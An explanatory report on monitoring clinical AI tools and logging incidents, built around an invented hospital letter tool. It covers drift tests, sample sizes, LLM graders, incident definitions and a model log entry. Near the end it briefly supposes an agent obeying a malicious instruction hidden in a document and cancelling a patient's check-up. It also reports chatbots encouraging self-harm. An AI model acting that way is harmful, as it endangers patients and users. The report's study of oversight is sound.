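A larger insurance market would not necessarily make AI tools safer. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk. Most relied on questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company set up its encryption, and many avoided closer checks for fear of losing customers to competitors. They mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security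 often saved nothing. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

If the invented hospital group's insurer worked this way, the group would pay $500,000 with or without the software that flags missing words. It would have less reason to spend $100,000 on the software than if it had no insurance, because the insurer would receive most of the benefit. Economists call this weaker incentive moral hazard. Insurers can limit it by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, but a premium tied to the measured error rate would also reward improvement.

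Cyber insurers eventually agreed on some minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think insurers might have softened the surge in ransomware if they had required these controls earlier, but competition for customers had weakened their bargaining position. AI insurers would face the same competition, with less agreement on which controls to require. Schwarcz and Wolff see little consensus on how to make many AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

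There seems to be no direct evidence on whether institutions hide AI incidents to protect their premiums. Cyber insurance gives some grounds for concern, although the motive there was fear of lawsuits rather than higher premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers supply to oversee investigations sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because a claimant could use it in court. Insurers therefore lack some of the data they need to learn which safeguards work.

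A badly designed premium could make the problem worse. If the underwriter charged more for each logged error, a hospital that never checked its letters would pay less than one that checked 800 a month. The underwriter could instead assume a high error rate until a hospital produces a sample that shows a lower one. This would work for letters, because a hospital can compare them with recordings, but it could not easily produce such a sample for a diagnostic tool whose mistakes come to light years later.

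## Can errors be found when the right answer is unknown?

An insurer, assessor or regulator can use a tool's error rate only if someone can work out the correct outputs. The invented hospital group produces 20,000 letters a month, too many for anyone to check them all against the recordings, and the right diagnosis may not be known for years.

Some researchers use signals that a computer can collect from every case even when the right answer is unknown, such as whether the inputs look unusual or whether other models agree with the tool. Luis and colleagues, who tested the FAMOS monitoring service on chest X-rays, suggest that such signals could give early warning of problems. Others hold that only checked outputs or known outcomes can show whether a tool is failing, because a signal can change while the tool works well or stay the same while it fails.

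### Tests for drift

A drift test compares recent data with data from an earlier period when the tool worked well. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give its general form. The test raises an alarm when

δ(*P*₀, *P*₁) > ε,

where *P*₀ is the distribution of the earlier data, *P*₁ is the distribution of the recent data, δ measures the distance between them and ε is a threshold.

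One common measure of distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Suppose the invented hospital group applies it to the length of consultations. A year ago 60% of recordings lasted less than ten minutes, and this month 52% did, a gap of eight percentage points. The statistic is the largest such gap at any length. With 20,000 recordings in each month, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 1.4 points only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. But it would also raise one for a gap of two points, which would probably make no difference to the letters, so someone has to decide how large a change matters.

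Drift tests need no ground truth, and they can reveal a new scanner, a new group of patients or a broken data feed. They can also detect harmless changes, like the new laboratory kit at Clalit that barely altered patients' risk scores. However, they miss faults that don't change the inputs. For example, if the provider replaces the model behind the letter tool, errors could double without any change in the recordings.

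The number of unusual cases can also be misleading. FAMOS reduced each X-ray to a short list of numbers and measured its distance from the average. Luis and colleagues calculated the cutoff for unusual images from the same X-rays and set it slightly above the 90th percentile, so a little under a tenth of the images would exceed it in almost any batch. This is a reasonable way to select images for a person to inspect, but the number selected would be about the same if the images were much better or much worse.

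A hospital can run the same kind of test on a tool's outputs. This would have caught the breast-screening tool that suddenly flagged three times as many mammograms, but it would probably miss a dropped "not" in a letter, because the letter would be only one word shorter. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes a test for models that keep adjusting to new data, which uses a model's uncertainty to estimate whether its errors have increased. This test depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong, so it could miss confident mistakes.

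*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, by Pavel Dolin and colleagues at Arizona State University, argues that hospitals should test for changed data and for worse performance separately. The performance test starts from the assumption that

*M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ,

where *M*₀ is the tool's earlier performance, *M*₁ is its present performance and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. The hospital rejects the assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. It also states in advance how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it will accept missing a real decline. Dolin and colleagues contrast this with current practice, in which clinicians check averages by hand from time to time and may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients. Stated error rates would also let a regulator judge whether a hospital's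 checks were good enough.

The paper argues for a method but does not test it in a hospital, and it does not cover language models. It proposes that a hospital test performance after finding a change in the data. This would be risky for a tool that its provider can update silently, because the tool may change when the data does not. A hospital with such a tool should test performance on a fixed schedule, whatever the drift tests show.

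### Waiting for the outcome

A bank can check its credit tool's scores against later defaults. But if it counts defaults over the first year of a loan, it will not have full results for January's loans until the following January.

The choice of measure also matters, because it can hide a real problem or suggest a false one. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. A hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed that doctors were seeing risk estimates that were too high or too low. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit models, points out that a change in the mix of cases can alter measures of ranking. A bank could see its model's ranking score fall even though the model assesses each applicant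 as well as before.

An institution can shorten the wait by using an earlier event as a substitute. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using hospital readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. A bank could similarly count missed payments in the first three months. However, the earlier event may stop predicting the later one. If the bank starts sending payment reminders, fewer borrowers will miss an early payment, but just as many may default later.

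### How many letters to read

For clinic letters, the invented hospital group relies on its monthly random sample. It wants to know if the rate of material errors rises from 1% to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 1%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate has reached 2%. The number of letters it needs is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790.

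The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% chances. The square roots measure how much the result for a single letter varies at each error rate. This is why the group reads about 800 letters a month.

Smaller changes take much more reading to detect. The group would need to read about 2,800 letters to detect a rise to 1.5%, but only about 80 to detect a rise to 5%.

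A sample can contain no errors even when the true error rate is above zero. If the rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 letters is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a rate near 1%, and a clean sample of 50 with a rate near 6%.

Random review is also poor at finding rare but dangerous errors. If one letter in 10,000 contains a tenfold overdose, the tool drafts about two such letters a month, and a sample of 800 has only an 8% chance of including one. A simple program that checks every letter for implausible doses would do much better.

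The reviewers' judgements can also be wrong. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores between physicians of 0.57 to 0.73 on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the invented group's reviewers find only four out of five errors, they will measure a true error rate of 1% as 0.8%. The group can still detect a rise as long as its reviewers stay equally strict, but it should not compare its rate with another hospital's, because the reviewers there may be stricter.

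### Checking the results repeatedly

If a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is run monthly for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Watching a running total causes a similar problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If the safety officer recalculates the error rate after every letter and stops when it looks bad, an unlucky run will eventually trigger an alarm even if the tool is no worse.

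Sequential tests solve this by requiring more evidence. The invented group could keep a score that starts at 1. For each letter it reads, it multiplies the score by 2 if the letter has a material error and by about 0.99 (0.98/0.99) if it does not. Each factor is the probability of that result at an error rate of 2%, divided by its probability at 1%.

If the true rate is 1%, the factors average 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The group can therefore check the score after every letter and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test continues.

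If the rate is 2% from the start, the score takes about 830 letters on average to reach 20, similar to the 790 for the fixed test. But if a bad update raises the rate to 10%, the score reaches 20 after only about 55 letters. At 800 letters a month, the group would get the alarm in about two working days instead of at the end of the month.

After a long period of good results, the score will be close to zero, so it will take a long time to rise when the tool gets worse. The group can prevent this by never letting the score fall below 1, as in the cumulative-sum charts that Luis and colleagues used. However, the 5% limit then no longer holds indefinitely. False alarms will occur sooner or later, and the group can only make them rare by raising the score that triggers an alarm.

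Running many tests at once also causes false alarms. If the group ran a separate monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate for each of 20 clinics, it would expect one false alarm a month. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) warns that the guarantee of its sequential test holds over time, but not across several thresholds at once. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, so that a hospital can monitor many clinics without having to deal with too many false alarms.

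### Agreement among several models

Another way to look for errors without ground truth is to give the same case to several models and treat disagreement as a warning. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this method at Stanford, using tools that detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The researchers trained five models of different designs on up to 18,370 scans, then compared the models' answers with a commercial tool's on 2,919 other scans. The method doesn't require access to the commercial tool's internals.

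| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 scans | 138 scans |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 scans | 454 scans |

The tool was wrong in 9% of the scans on which all five other models agreed with it, and in 35% of the rest. But all five also agreed with it on 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter. Most of these scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked like one. Adding more models of the same kind would probably not remove these errors.

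Warning radiologists about every disagreement would have flagged 1,302 scans, or 45% of the total, so the team set stricter limits. If the tool reported a bleed, the radiologist would get a warning only when two or fewer of the five models agreed with it. If the tool reported no bleed, the radiologist would get a warning only when none of the models agreed.

The team calculated how much these warnings could improve accuracy, assuming that radiologists would correct the errors flagged. When the tool reported a bleed, the gain in accuracy far exceeded the rate of false alarms in every setting. When it reported no bleed, whether the gain exceeded the false alarm rate depended on how common bleeds were. If 30% of patients had a bleed, as in Stanford's emergency department, accuracy rose by 3.4% and false alarms occurred in 1.1% of cases. If only 5% had one, as among outpatients, false alarms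 occurred in 1.4% of cases and accuracy rose by only 0.41%, because the tool was already right about nearly all of those patients.

The monitor also needs ground truth at the start, because someone has to label the scans used to train its five models. In the 2025 paper, the benefit of more training data levelled off at around 10,000 scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) found that it levelled off at about a quarter of the data, or some 4,600 scans. Either number of labelled scans would be difficult for a small hospital to obtain. The 2026 paper also found that the monitor's performance differed by patients' sex, age and race, so a hospital that relied on it would protect some groups less well than others.

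### Language models as graders

The most popular automated check for letters and summaries is to have a second language model grade them. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a study in which a language model graded each summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. The model's scores agreed well with the physicians', at 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

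*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM graders often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but agreement depended heavily on the task. Graders may favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from related models.

The most useful evidence for monitoring comes from real patients at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI assistant that answers questions before and after surgery. Physicians judged 1,285 of its responses and found 357 incorrect, including incomplete answers and replies to questions outside the assistant's remit. An automated grader given the same criteria and approved medical guidance caught 322 of the 357 (90%). It also flagged 50 of the 928 correct responses (5.4%).

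In that study, 87% of the flagged responses were incorrect. With the same grader, that share would be much lower for the invented letter tool because its errors are far rarer. The table shows the results expected for 20,000 drafts if the grader were as accurate as it was at Mayo.

| True error rate | Bad drafts | Bad drafts flagged | Good drafts flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 180 | 1,067 | 1,247 |
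| 2% | 400 | 361 | 1,056 | 1,417 |

At an error rate of 1%, only one flagged draft in seven would contain an error, but the grader would still be an efficient way to find errors. Reading all 1,247 flagged drafts would take about 208 hours and reveal 180 errors in time to correct them, while reading 800 random drafts would take 133 hours and reveal about eight.

The grader is less suited to measuring the error rate. When the true error rate doubles, the share of drafts it flags rises only from 6.2% to 7.1%. An update that made the grader flag 6.2% of good drafts instead of 5.4% would produce the same rise, and the group could not tell which had happened without reading a random sample of drafts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* therefore recommends that hospitals keep the grader on one version and retest it before any update.

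The Mayo result may also overstate how well the grader performs, because the assistant and the grader used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could have made the same mistakes. However, in half of the 50 false alarms, the grader applied a stricter standard than the physicians, objecting that an answer they had accepted was incomplete or not specific enough.

A German study, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested six models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so patients' data need not leave the building. In one task, the models looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The best combination of model and instructions found 90% of the major and critical errors, but with many false alarms. The worst used a version of MedGemma and found 13%, so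 a model made for medical use isn't necessarily good at finding these errors.

More detailed instructions did not reliably help. In the error-finding task, they raised the detection rate of four models but lowered MedGemma's by almost ten percentage points. Combining several models into a jury had no measurable benefit. In a separate task, the grader the team chose for closer study overrated the accuracy of report summaries. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. A hospital would still have to test a grader on its own letters, because good results on one task did not carry over to another.

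### What people notice

Automated monitoring is most mature in cloud computing, where companies have used it for years. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, counting any failure or fault in a service as an incident, whether or not it harmed anyone. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors found the rest.

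The monitors for generative AI were also less precise, as 11.0% of their alarms were false, compared with 6.6% of reports from people. Many were adapted from monitors for older services, where the usual signs of trouble are failed requests and slow responses. One, for example, raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. Such a monitor counts a fluent but wrong answer as a successful call, and Chen and colleagues found that users were often the ones to report bad output.

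These figures show that the monitors missed many incidents, but not that people catch most of what monitors miss, because the records include only incidents that someone or something detected. Nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and monitoring has probably improved since early 2024. People also notice some faults more easily than others. Anyone can see that a reply is gibberish, but a clinician may sign a letter with a missing "not", and the patient may have no reason to doubt it.

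Reports from the public are still needed to find harms that do not appear in a company's or hospital's own data. Sidhu and colleagues argue that providers and deployers may both be unable to detect harm spread thinly across many people, in which case its discovery depends entirely on those affected. They also warn that more automated monitoring means more alerts for staff to sort through. If a hospital adds a drift test, a second model and a grader, its staff could have less time to read reports from patients and clinicians.

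### A trial that could settle the dispute

The Mayo and German studies tested whether graders find individual errors, but not whether a grader would reveal that a tool had become worse, which a hospital needs to know after an update. A trial could compare how well automated alarms and random human review detect such a decline.

The invented hospital group could run such a trial for a year without affecting patients, because nobody would send the drafts it produced. Each month an engineer would toss a coin to decide whether copies of that month's recordings went through the current letter tool or a version with a planted fault that doubles the error rate. The faults would vary, from missing negatives to confusion between similar drug names. The drift tests, a second transcription model and a grader would process all 20,000 drafts, while clinicians compared a random 800 with the recordings.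 The clinicians would not know which version had produced the drafts or which ones the software had flagged, since seeing a flag may make them look harder or simply agree with it.

The random review is the benchmark for any automated alarm. If the clinicians find nearly all the errors in the drafts they read, the review should detect a doubled error rate in about four out of five faulty months, with a false alarm in about one out of 20 normal months. An automated alarm that performed as well could replace much of the reading. Processing more drafts would not make an alarm an adequate replacement if it reacted to longer consultations but not to missing negatives.

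One group would have only about six faulty months, too few to distinguish a method that detects 80% of faults from one that detects 95%. Several hospitals would therefore need to run the trial and pool their results. For diagnostic tools, they could use scans from several years ago, because many of the correct answers are now in the patients' later records.

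## What should count as an incident, and what should the log record?

When the invented hospital group finds an error, someone has to decide whether to log it as an incident. The main definitions differ most on errors that harm nobody.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). If harm could plausibly follow but has not, the OECD calls the event a "hazard".

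The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases taken mostly from news reports, is more inclusive. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" and an "issue" as a risk that has not yet led to such an event.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), CSET's proposal for mandatory reporting, starts from the OECD's definition of an incident but adds near misses. It leaves out hazards, which Dixon and Frase treat as unsafe conditions rather than events.

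Suppose five things happen at the invented hospital group in one month.

| Invented event | OECD | CSET | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter omits a penicillin allergy; the patient gets penicillin and spends two nights in hospital | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A letter doubles a dose; the patient is sick for two days | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A letter doubles a dose; a pharmacist notices before handing over the drug | Hazard | Near miss, reportable | Incident |
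| A patient says a wrong letter delayed treatment and made them worse; nobody can find the recording or the letter | Not established | Not established | Incident |
| In a test, the tool drops allergies when an interpreter is speaking; no real letter is affected | Hazard | Hazard | Issue |
| **Events that count** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

The EU AI Act's category of serious incident is even narrower and might cover only the patient who went to hospital. A hospital that counts four incidents may therefore be at least as safe as one that counts two.

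Part of the disagreement is about labels, because the OECD's reporting form also accepts hazards. But Dixon and Frase have good reason to separate near misses from other hazards. Unlike the test with the interpreter, a near miss can show what prevented the harm, such as the pharmacist's check, which the hospital can then strengthen.

Events can be hard to categorize from a news story. Classifiers marked 41 cases in the AI Incident Database as harm and 15 as near misses, but could not tell for another 44. A hospital should do better, since it can usually check the recording and ask the patient.

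### The case for and against logging near misses

The main argument for logging near misses is that they are so common. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) review incident reporting in nine American industries and cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that logged only harmful incidents would lose most of this evidence and could learn only after someone was hurt.

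Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. NASA's confidential scheme has received more than two million reports, and some revealed hazards that no other source had. Wei and Heim say the scheme succeeded because it protects reporters, NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator involved the industry in designing it from the start.

The same design worked much less well on American railroads. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for them, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A hospital that collects reports of near misses but changes nothing could lose its staff's cooperation in the same way.

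Near misses also take time to log. The outside assessor estimates that the invented group's clinicians correct nearly 80 bad drafts a month. Logging them at 15 minutes each would take about 20 hours. Investigating each one for four hours would bring the total to more than 300 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

A log of near misses can also mislead, because it contains only the errors that people catch. In the assessor's test, clinicians caught nearly all the wrong doses but a fifth of the missing words. Wrong doses would make up about 60% of the group's near misses, although they are a quarter of the tool's errors. A manager who set priorities from the log would focus on wrong doses, which clinicians already catch nearly every time.

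The group could reduce the work by letting clinicians tick an error type on a short list when they correct a material error. The safety officer would then investigate only clusters of similar errors and single errors that could have killed someone.

People other than clinicians should also be able to add to the log. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reports identified the most new incidents, but reports from patients, families and risk managers added others. In a European poll they also cite, 81% of consumers who had problems with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. If patients behave similarly, they will report most problems with letters to the hospital or to nobody.

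### One faulty update, 400 letters

If an update to the letter tool spoils 400 letters, the group could count one incident for the fault or 400 for the letters. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the open problems in defining AI incidents.

If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies many people, an editor of an incident database can't write up every case. McGregor and colleagues, editors of the AI Incident Database, therefore proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same system, the same causes and similar harms. Each variant gets its own number, so people can still refer to a particular case. If the checkpoint errors were incident 57, the individual misidentifications would be numbered 57.1, 57.2 and so on.

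This is harder to apply in a hospital because the harms are not similar. One spoiled letter may lead to a patient being admitted while the other 399 cause no harm. The group also won't know at first which letters have the same cause. Some may lack an allergy because of the update, and others because nobody mentioned the allergy in the consultation. The group can log the letters together at first and move the exceptions to a separate entry later.

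Whether a log counts entries or harms can greatly change the trend it shows. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, representing two harms, and 12 for 2025, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold. Most of the estimated harms in 2025 probably came from three entries that combined many cases, since six of the others concerned individual people and three concerned safety tests.

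The group should keep separate counts of faults, letters and people harmed, and never add them together. Regulators may allow a single report for related events. For example, according to act legal, providers of the largest general-purpose models may report similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

### What the official forms ask

Whoever fills in the log will often have to copy parts of it into an outside report. The table compares the European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), with the OECD's and CSET's proposals.

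| | Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | When the incident began, ended and came to light, and when the company realised it was reportable | First known occurrence (optional) | First and last known occurrence |
| System version | EU database number, model, serial number, software and firmware versions | Name and version (optional) | Standard documents describing the system, the model and its training data |
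| Causality | Likely cause in free text; root cause in the final report | Required choice from a list that includes direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and human error | Technical factors, and separately factors such as misuse or weak governance |
| Harm | Legal category, description of effects, estimated number of users affected | Required type and severity; optional numbers of deaths, injuries and people affected | Type, and seven severity factors such as duration, number of people exposed and whether the harm can be put right |

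The OECD's form requires seven of its 29 items, and the software version is not one of them. Leaving it optional makes the form easier for a patient or journalist to complete, but a hospital should always give the version, because an authority needs it to connect reports from different hospitals. CSET's documents contain more technical detail, but they may describe the product in general rather than the version that failed.

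The Commission's question about "users affected" doesn't suit the letter tool, because its users are clinicians and the people it can injure are patients. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that counts users and non-users separately and lets the reporter mark each number as known, estimated or unknown. They also point out that the "end" of an incident could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For example, wrong letters could stay in family doctors' files for months after a hospital corrects the tool.

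### A complete log entry

The following entry is invented. It has more detail than any of the three forms requires, because the hospital has to act on the incident as well as report it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 57, with letters 57.1 to 57.400 |
| What happened | Between 2 and 5 March 2026, 500 drafts left out an allergy that someone had mentioned in the consultation. Clinicians restored it in 100 drafts and signed the other 400 without it. |
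| System | Letter tool version 4.2, which replaced version 4.1 on Monday 2 March at 06:00; hospital letter template 11 |
| Detection | Thursday 5 March, 15:20: a hospital pharmacist noticed that a letter lacked the patient's penicillin allergy. By 16:15 the safety officer had found the same gap in eight of ten other letters about patients with allergies. |
| Severity | 5 March: no known harm; could be fatal. 9 March: serious harm; could be fatal. |
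| Affected people | 400 patients. One, whose letter went out on 4 March, received penicillin, had a severe reaction and spent two nights in hospital. Pharmacists stopped dangerous prescriptions for three others. 387 came to no harm. Staff could not reach nine, so their outcomes are unknown. |
| Preserved inputs and outputs | Recordings, drafts and signed letters for all 500 cases, with the tool's settings and the letter template. The safety officer made a read-only copy on 5 March, before anyone changed the system. |
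| Containment | 5 March, 16:30: the group paused the tool, and clinicians went back to dictation. 6 March: staff searched all 3,800 consultations since the update and warned the 400 patients' family doctors. |
| Outside reports | Provider, 5 March; medical-device regulator, 10 March |
| Suspected cause | 5 March: the new version does not recognise allergies. |
| Confirmed cause | 11 March: staff ran 50 of the recordings through version 4.2 again. The tool captured the allergy every time, but put it in a new data field that the hospital's template did not print. |
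| Contributing factors | The provider announced the new field in an email to a mailbox that nobody read. The group had tested the update by checking the tool's output, not the finished letter. |
| Correction | 12 March: the template now prints the field, and staff sent 400 corrected letters. The test for each update now includes 50 recordings with allergies and a check of the finished letters. |
| Closure | The tool restarted on 16 March. Staff then checked 300 letters that should have mentioned an allergy, and all of them did. The medical director closed the entry on 27 March, with nine outcomes still unknown. |

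The clean sample of 300 at closure still leaves room for a fault in up to about 1% of such letters.

The entry also shows how a log of near misses could have helped. Clinicians were restoring about 25 missing allergies a day, but each saw too few to suspect the update. If they had logged one correction in five, the safety officer would have had about five similar entries by Monday evening. Pausing the tool then would have prevented about 300 of the 400 bad letters, including the one that led to the hospital stay.

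### Severity and cause

The entry grades actual harm and possible harm separately. On 5 March the group knew of no injured patient, so a grade based only on actual harm would have put the problem at the bottom of the list. The OECD uses a single scale with five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. On that scale, the entry would have risen from serious hazard to serious incident on 9 March.

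Dixon and Frase list what a severity grade should take into account but leave the rating scheme to later work, because people judge severity differently in different contexts. Grades for possible harm are easy to inflate, since one can imagine almost any wrong letter leading to a death. The group could require staff to write down a realistic way for the harm to happen, which takes one sentence for a letter that omits a penicillin allergy.

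Suspected and confirmed causes also need separate fields. The safety officer first guessed that the new version did not recognise allergies. If the log had recorded this as fact, the group might have waited for the provider to fix a model that was working properly. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that reporters first describe what the system did, without explaining why. A suspicion should count as confirmed only after a test that could have proved it wrong, such as running the recordings again.

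Root-cause analysis means working backwards from the harm to conditions that someone can change. One method, fault-tree analysis, uses a diagram with the harm at the top and the events that had to combine to produce it underneath. The invented patient was injured because the template dropped the allergy, the clinician missed the omission, the family doctor had no other warning and prescribed penicillin, and the pharmacist did not stop the prescription. Preventing any one of these failures would have prevented the injury.

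Clinicians missed the omission in four out of five drafts, so telling them to be more careful would probably achieve little, whereas printing the new field removes the problem for all of them. Someone recording the incident could easily stop at the clinician's mistake and miss this fix, especially if the form offers "human error" as a cause.

The analysis is harder for AI agents, because they carry out tasks in several steps and can act on other systems. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) that looks for three kinds of cause:

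- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as the tools the agent can use or a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads.
- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in carrying out the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

Suppose the invented letter tool could also book appointments, and it cancelled a patient's cancer check-up. It might have misread "no check-up until after the scan" as "no check-up". It might have followed an instruction in a referral letter, or its training might have made it too quick to clear duplicate bookings. The signed clinic letter would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a record of what the tool read and each action it took, and information about how the developers built it.

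The hospital cannot investigate some causes itself. Dixon and Frase therefore want an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American transport accidents. Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to take part in the Board's investigations because it has no power to regulate them.

### Blame and lawsuits

An incident log depends on people writing down what they know. According to Wei and Heim, fear of being identified and punished is one of the main reasons individuals don't report, and it persists even in anonymous schemes. It may also affect which incidents they report. If clinicians thought the group would hold the errors they missed against them, they might log the tool's strange spellings but not a wrong dose they had signed off on.

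An investigator can't ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, so a confidential log, in which only the safety officer knows who reported an event, is probably better for a hospital. The invented entry identifies people by role and doesn't name the clinicians who signed the 400 letters. If one of them had behaved recklessly, the group could deal with that in a separate process.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold someone responsible for them. Someone who expects a fine has little reason to volunteer information. But a patient who spent two nights in hospital because of a mistake has a legitimate interest in knowing who was at fault, so a log that could never be used against anyone would be unfair to that patient.

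Lawsuits make the conflict worse. In many countries an injured patient's lawyer can demand relevant documents from the hospital, which American courts call discovery. The sentence "nobody read the provider's email" would help other staff prevent a repeat, but it would also help the patient prove negligence. A cautious manager might try to protect the hospital by writing "communication issue" instead, which would help neither the staff nor the patient. In cyber insurance, some lawyers similarly prefer not to have a record of a company's safeguards.

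Careful wording can reduce the risk. The Commission's draft template, unlike its draft guidance, says that submitting a report does not mean concluding that the AI system failed or caused the incident. A hospital could put a similar statement in its log and record suspicions separately from findings. This would protect someone whose early guess is wrong, but only a change in the law could shield facts that the hospital later confirms.

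Vague definitions also let companies avoid disclosing problems. Wei and Heim describe how American car manufacturers, faced with unclear rules on which safety documents to hand over, denied that defects existed or were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same defects.

### Would a wider definition prevent more harm than it costs?

Data-breach laws in American states provide some evidence that a wider definition can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023), who found that where states exempted encrypted data from their reporting rules, companies did not report thefts of it even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. But these were actual thefts that companies had to disclose, so the result may not apply to near misses in a hospital's own log.

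A trial could test this directly by randomly assigning 20 of the 40 hospitals that use the invented letter tool to log only harm, and the other 20 to log near misses as well. For a year, reviewers who don't know which hospitals log near misses would compare a random sample of signed letters with the recordings. They would count bad letters rather than log entries, because a wider definition produces more entries even if nothing else changes.

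The wider log would have to do better than other uses of the same time. Suppose the invented group spends 60 hours a month on it, 20 making entries and 40 following them up. In that time, staff could instead read 360 drafts flagged by an automated grader. If the grader were as accurate as the one at the Mayo Clinic, staff would find about 52 errors. Clinicians would have caught about 20 of these anyway, so the reading would prevent about 32 bad letters a month. To match this, the wider log would have to cut the roughly 120 bad letters now sent each month by about a quarter. To detect a difference that large, reviewers would need to check about 36,000 letters in each half of the trial, or 150 per hospital per month, and more if the hospitals differ greatly.

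The trial should also record how quickly each hospital stops a bad update, since logging near misses may help most with this. Catching the allergy fault on Monday would have prevented about 300 bad letters, while a year of reading flagged drafts would prevent about 380. Counting only this benefit, the wider log would prevent more bad letters than reading flagged drafts if it caught two such updates a year, but not if it caught only one.

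## What can a risk dashboard show?

Most administrators, insurers and regulators see a dashboard that reduces the incident log and monitoring results to a few figures, charts and colours. They rarely read the individual log entries.

In one quarter, the invented hospital group's tool drafts 60,000 letters, 600 of which contain a material error. If clinicians do as well as they did in the outside assessor's test, they notice about 230 of the errors. They log 20. The safety officer puts each entry in a category, so a missing allergy and a missing follow-up date both become "omission". An analyst then counts each entry once, so a fault that spoiled 400 letters has the same weight as a single wrong dose. Dividing by the number of letters gives 3.3 reports per 10,000, which no longer shows which clinics had the problems. If 3.3 is below the group's limit, the board sees a green square on the dashboard.

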